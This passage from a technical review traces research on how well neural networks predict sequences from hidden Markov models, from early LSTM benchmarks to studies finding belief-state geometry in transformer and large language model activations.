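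BSI also started with a large advantage over the networks, because it had a list of candidate automata that included the true one in both successful cases. The list would also have included the true automaton in the 2022 test, since BSI's candidates and the test automata come from the same enumeration. States whose next symbol is certain help BSI eliminate candidates quickly. Only 3,813 of the 36,660 candidates could have produced the full Even Process sequence, and most of the elimination happened within the first 128 symbols. When the true process was not on the list, BSI kept moving to larger automata as the data grew. If a process can produce every sequence, the only candidate that allows them all is the single-state coin, however much memory the process has.

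Strelioff and Crutchfield checked whether BSI recovered the structure, the entropy rate and the statistical complexity, but did not measure how accurately it predicted symbols. Their two successful cases could not have shown an advantage in prediction, because they gave the two symbols equal probability in state A of both processes, which makes a constant guess as accurate as the optimal predictor. BSI may well outperform LSTMs on the 798 automata, since it would be given the family they come from, but testing this would require running it on the same 2,500 symbols.

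## From larger automata to the inside of transformers

The 2022 automata had at most four states. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2024) tested automata with hundreds of states in *Complexity-calibrated benchmarks for machine learning reveal when prediction algorithms succeed and mislead*, first posted in 2023. They made 100 automata, starting each with 300 candidate states. They randomly chose a destination for every state and symbol, and randomly drew each state's symbol probabilities. They then kept the largest set of states that can all reach one another, typically around 240 states, or about 80% of the candidates.

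Unlike the 2022 automata, these can emit both symbols in every state.

The new test counts errors instead of correct guesses, so its benchmark, the minimum error, is one minus the best accuracy. The optimal predictor is wrong whenever a state emits its less likely symbol. If a state's probability of emitting a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its less likely symbol has a probability between 0 and 1/2, and 1/4 on average. With hundreds of states, no single state has much weight, so the minimum error is near 1/4 for almost every automaton. For 240 states visited equally often, its standard deviation across automata would be about 0.009. For the same reason, the entropy rate is close to 0.72 bits, and 0s and 1s are about equally common, so always guessing the same symbol is wrong about half the time.

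### What a short window costs

Marzen and colleagues wanted to test the "next-generation reservoir computer", a design from 2021 that despite its name has no recurrent network. It feeds the last m symbols and the products of pairs of them into logistic regression, which makes it the GLM of the 2022 study with extra terms. Fano's inequality limits any predictor of this type, however many terms it has. For two symbols it reads

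H(error rate) ≥ uncertainty about the next symbol, given what the predictor has seen.

If a predictor is wrong a fraction e of the time, its guess leaves at most H(e) bits of uncertainty about the symbol. The guess can't contain more information about the symbol than the window it came from, so the window also leaves at most H(e) bits.

After 15 symbols, the uncertainty was still about 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits, above the entropy rate of 0.72 bits. That is nearly the whole difference between the entropy rate and the 1 bit of uncertainty before any symbol is seen. Since H(0.4) = 0.97, an uncertainty of 0.97 bits implies an error rate of at least 40%, which is 60% higher than the minimum of 25%. Marzen and colleagues give this 60% as the bound for windows of reasonable length. The inequality is loose, because at 0.72 bits it would allow an error rate of 20%, although even the optimal predictor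 is wrong 25% of the time.

The added error can be far larger for other processes. In one example, the gap between two events lasts at least n steps with probability 1/n. The lowest possible error is 0.01%, but a predictor that uses only the last five symbols is wrong at least 2% of the time.

The comparison with trained networks used a window of ten symbols. The ten symbols and their 100 products make 110 inputs to the final sum, so the LSTM had 110 nodes, and the ordinary reservoirs also had 110 inputs. The LSTMs beat all the reservoirs but still made about 50% more errors than the minimum. Their accuracy was therefore about 62.5%, compared with a possible 75% and 50% for a constant guess, so they achieved half of the improvement that memory makes possible. On the 2022 scale, their accuracy fell short by about 17%.

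Marzen and colleagues conclude that the field needs better recurrent architectures. Whether this follows depends on how much data the networks had, and neither the preprint nor the published version gives the number of training symbols. With 2,500 symbols, as in 2022, a network would pass through each of the 240 states about ten times, far too few to work out where 480 arrows lead. With hundreds of millions of symbols, the same errors would be evidence of a weakness in the LSTM or the way it was trained. Marzen and colleagues concede that large random automata don't resemble real-world signals, and that poor scores on processes with such long memories may not surprise anyone.

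### Belief states

An observer who has read 15 symbols from one of these automata is still unsure of its state. The best the observer can do is keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. When a symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in state j = [sum over states i of (old belief in i) × (probability that i emits x and moves to j)] ÷ (probability of x under the old belief).

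With the diagram's probabilities for the Even Process, an observer's initial belief is the long-run shares, 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. The probability that the process is in A and emits a 1 is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the probability that it is in B and emits a 1 is 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. These are equal, so if the first symbol is a 1, the belief becomes 1/2 for each state. A second 1 returns it to 3/4 and 1/4. Only A can emit a 0, so the observer knows the state from the first 0 onward. This process has just four belief states, and two of them occur only before the first 0.

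In a general hidden Markov model, the same symbol can lead from one state to several others. An observer may then never become certain of the current state, and the observer's belief can take infinitely many values. One example is the Mess3 process, which has three states and three symbols. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state has a different most likely symbol, emitted with a probability of 77%. Any symbol can accompany a move to any state. A belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the points together form a fractal.

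In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that these points would appear inside a transformer trained only to guess the next symbol. Two belief states may give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for a later one, so a network that merged them would predict later symbols less accurately.

Their transformer had four layers and a context of ten symbols. At each position it holds 64 numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Shai and colleagues recorded these activations for all possible inputs and calculated the correct belief state for each input. Then they fitted a linear regression,

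b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is the list of activations, b the belief state, and W and c the fitted weights and constants. For Mess3, the fitted points from the last layer reproduced the fractal. The picture emerged gradually during training, and it survived when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. As a control, they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. This kept the target shape but destroyed its connection with what the network had read, and the regression then placed every point near the center of the triangle.

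The second process, Random-Random-XOR, can show that the network represents more than the next symbol's probabilities. Mess3 can't, because its next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state. Random-Random-XOR emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who doesn't know where in this cycle the process is can have 36 different belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the correct distances between belief states with an R-squared of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R-squared of only 0.31.

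Shai and colleagues didn't find the belief states of this process in any single layer, only in the combined activations of all the layers. Combining layers also gave the regression several times as many inputs, but they describe the shuffled control only for Mess3. They also didn't test whether the network uses the belief states to make its predictions. Linear belief states aren't necessary for a perfect score, since someone had built a transformer by hand that solves Random-Random-XOR without them.

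### Two ways of testing a network

All three tests use a source whose best possible predictor is calculable, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | 2022 test | 2023 test | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 to 4 | about 240 | 3 and 5 |
| Most flexible network | LSTM, up to 121 nodes | LSTM, 110 nodes | Transformer, 4 layers |
| Training data | 2,500 symbols | not stated | about 640 million symbols |
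| What was scored | Accuracy and rate of the guesses | Errors relative to the minimum | Match between activations and belief states |

The last column's total comes from a million training steps, each on 64 fresh sequences of ten symbols. That is about 256,000 times as much data as in 2022, so overfitting was hardly possible. Only Mess3 lacks the deterministic property. Random-Random-XOR is a PDFA, and an observer who has worked out where the process is in its cycle knows the causal state.

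The results are compatible, because a network can predict a source poorly after 2,500 symbols and represent it accurately after 640 million. Shai and colleagues found that the belief states became more accurate as the transformer's predictions approached the optimum. One would therefore expect poor belief states in the LSTMs that did badly in 2022, but nobody seems to have checked.

Marzen is an author of both the 2022 study and the 2024 transformer paper, and Riechers is an author of both the 2023 and 2024 papers. All three papers use the theory of causal states. But a direct influence of the 2022 experiment on the transformer work is not well documented. Shai and colleagues cite neither earlier test, and they took Mess3 from a different paper by Marzen and Crutchfield, published in 2017.

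*Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) does cite the 2022 study but takes a different approach. It builds the belief update into the network as one matrix per symbol and trains the entries. The networks recovered the automata exactly, but they learned from strings labeled with acceptance probabilities, which are much more informative than a stream of symbols.

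### Recurrent networks and transformers

If belief states come from the task, they should also appear in recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon report in which Keenan Pepper found them there for the same processes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats the geometry of belief states as common to transformers and recurrent networks, and studies how a transformer builds it through attention, the operation that combines information from different positions.

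The architectures still differ in how easily they learn to track a state. A recurrent network can apply the update once per symbol, for as long as the sequence lasts. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can combine the effects of neighboring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so that each layer doubles the length it can cover.

*On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) compares a one-layer recurrent network with transformers of one to seven layers. Each network was trained on 5 million sequences of 120 symbols per source. The recurrent network learned faster on every task and was at least as accurate as the transformers by the end. On randomly drawn hidden Markov models, where the influence of earlier symbols fades quickly, a shallow transformer was enough for any length. On most of the sources with longer memories, the length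 a transformer could handle grew roughly exponentially with its depth, consistent with the doubling argument. By that argument, four layers can cover 16 symbols, which is more than the ten-symbol sequences of Shai and colleagues required.

All the transformers failed to learn one source, even on short sequences. Its symbols move a hidden state around a cycle, and a signal appears only rarely, after which the next symbol reveals the state. Every other prediction is uninformative, so the network seldom gets useful feedback. The recurrent network learned this source too. When Hu and colleagues supplied the correct belief state at every step as the training target, transformers learned to compute belief states for all the sources they tried. The transformers probably failed on the hard source because the feedback was sparse.

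### Belief states in language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the question to large language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, without training the models on them. Several of the researchers, including Shai and Riechers, work at Simplex, which studies the representations inside AI systems. The team used 40 sources with three or four states each, chosen partly because language models predict such sources well. A linear regression recovered the belief states with a best R-squared between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random targets gave very low values.

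The high values partly reflect simple memory of recent letters. Balcells and colleagues also fed the models letters without the source's long-range structure, and a regression could often still recover much of the belief that the latest letters would imply. For two of the four families of sources, the activations clearly contained more information about the belief state than next-letter probabilities could explain. For Mess3, the belief state and the next-letter probabilities again cannot be separated.

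They also changed the activations at the last ten positions to match a different belief state. In the later layers, this moved the model's prediction toward what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. This tested whether the model uses the belief state, which the 2024 work had not done. But a belief state contains the next-letter probabilities, so the intervention changed those too, and it is still unknown whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

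Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that language models approximate the optimum from a window of recent symbols instead of updating a belief step by step. They compared 12 open models with standard algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state source. Its attention fell mostly on the latest symbols, and its output weights almost equaled those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols.

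Dai and colleagues found belief states that they could decode with a regression but that seemed to have no effect on the output. In OLMo-2-1B, the regression fitted well, but replacing the activations with those from another sequence didn't steer the output at all. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the replacement failed in the first few layers and worked in later ones. The OLMo result is stronger evidence against belief states than the early Qwen failures, which could occur even if the model uses belief states, because later layers can rebuild the original belief from the positions that weren't replaced.

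The two teams' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Balcells and colleagues found that the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as someone who knows the source exactly but sees only the last three to five letters. On small sources where older letters soon stop mattering, a good window predictor and a belief tracker give nearly the same answers. The 2023 automata would distinguish the two, since 15 symbols from these automata reveal almost nothing, but a language model probably couldn't learn 240 states from a prompt.

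A further problem is that nobody knows the hidden states of natural language. A joint belief over many hidden states would also need far more numbers than a residual stream has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that a transformer can avoid this joint belief when several independent processes generate the data, by keeping a separate belief for each process. For five processes with three states each, a joint belief over the 243 combined states takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten.

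Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, made up for the missing hidden states by adding one. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) the active direction changed to a neighbor. A small transformer trained on 102 million tokens of this text represented the belief about the active direction with an R-squared of 0.49. A control trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognizing the current direction, and the ring structure added only 0.08.

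*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states in a pretrained language model without planting any there first. The method looks for groups of internal features whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such shapes can also arise when each feature covers a different range of contexts, so the search included tests of prediction and intervention. Only one group passed both.
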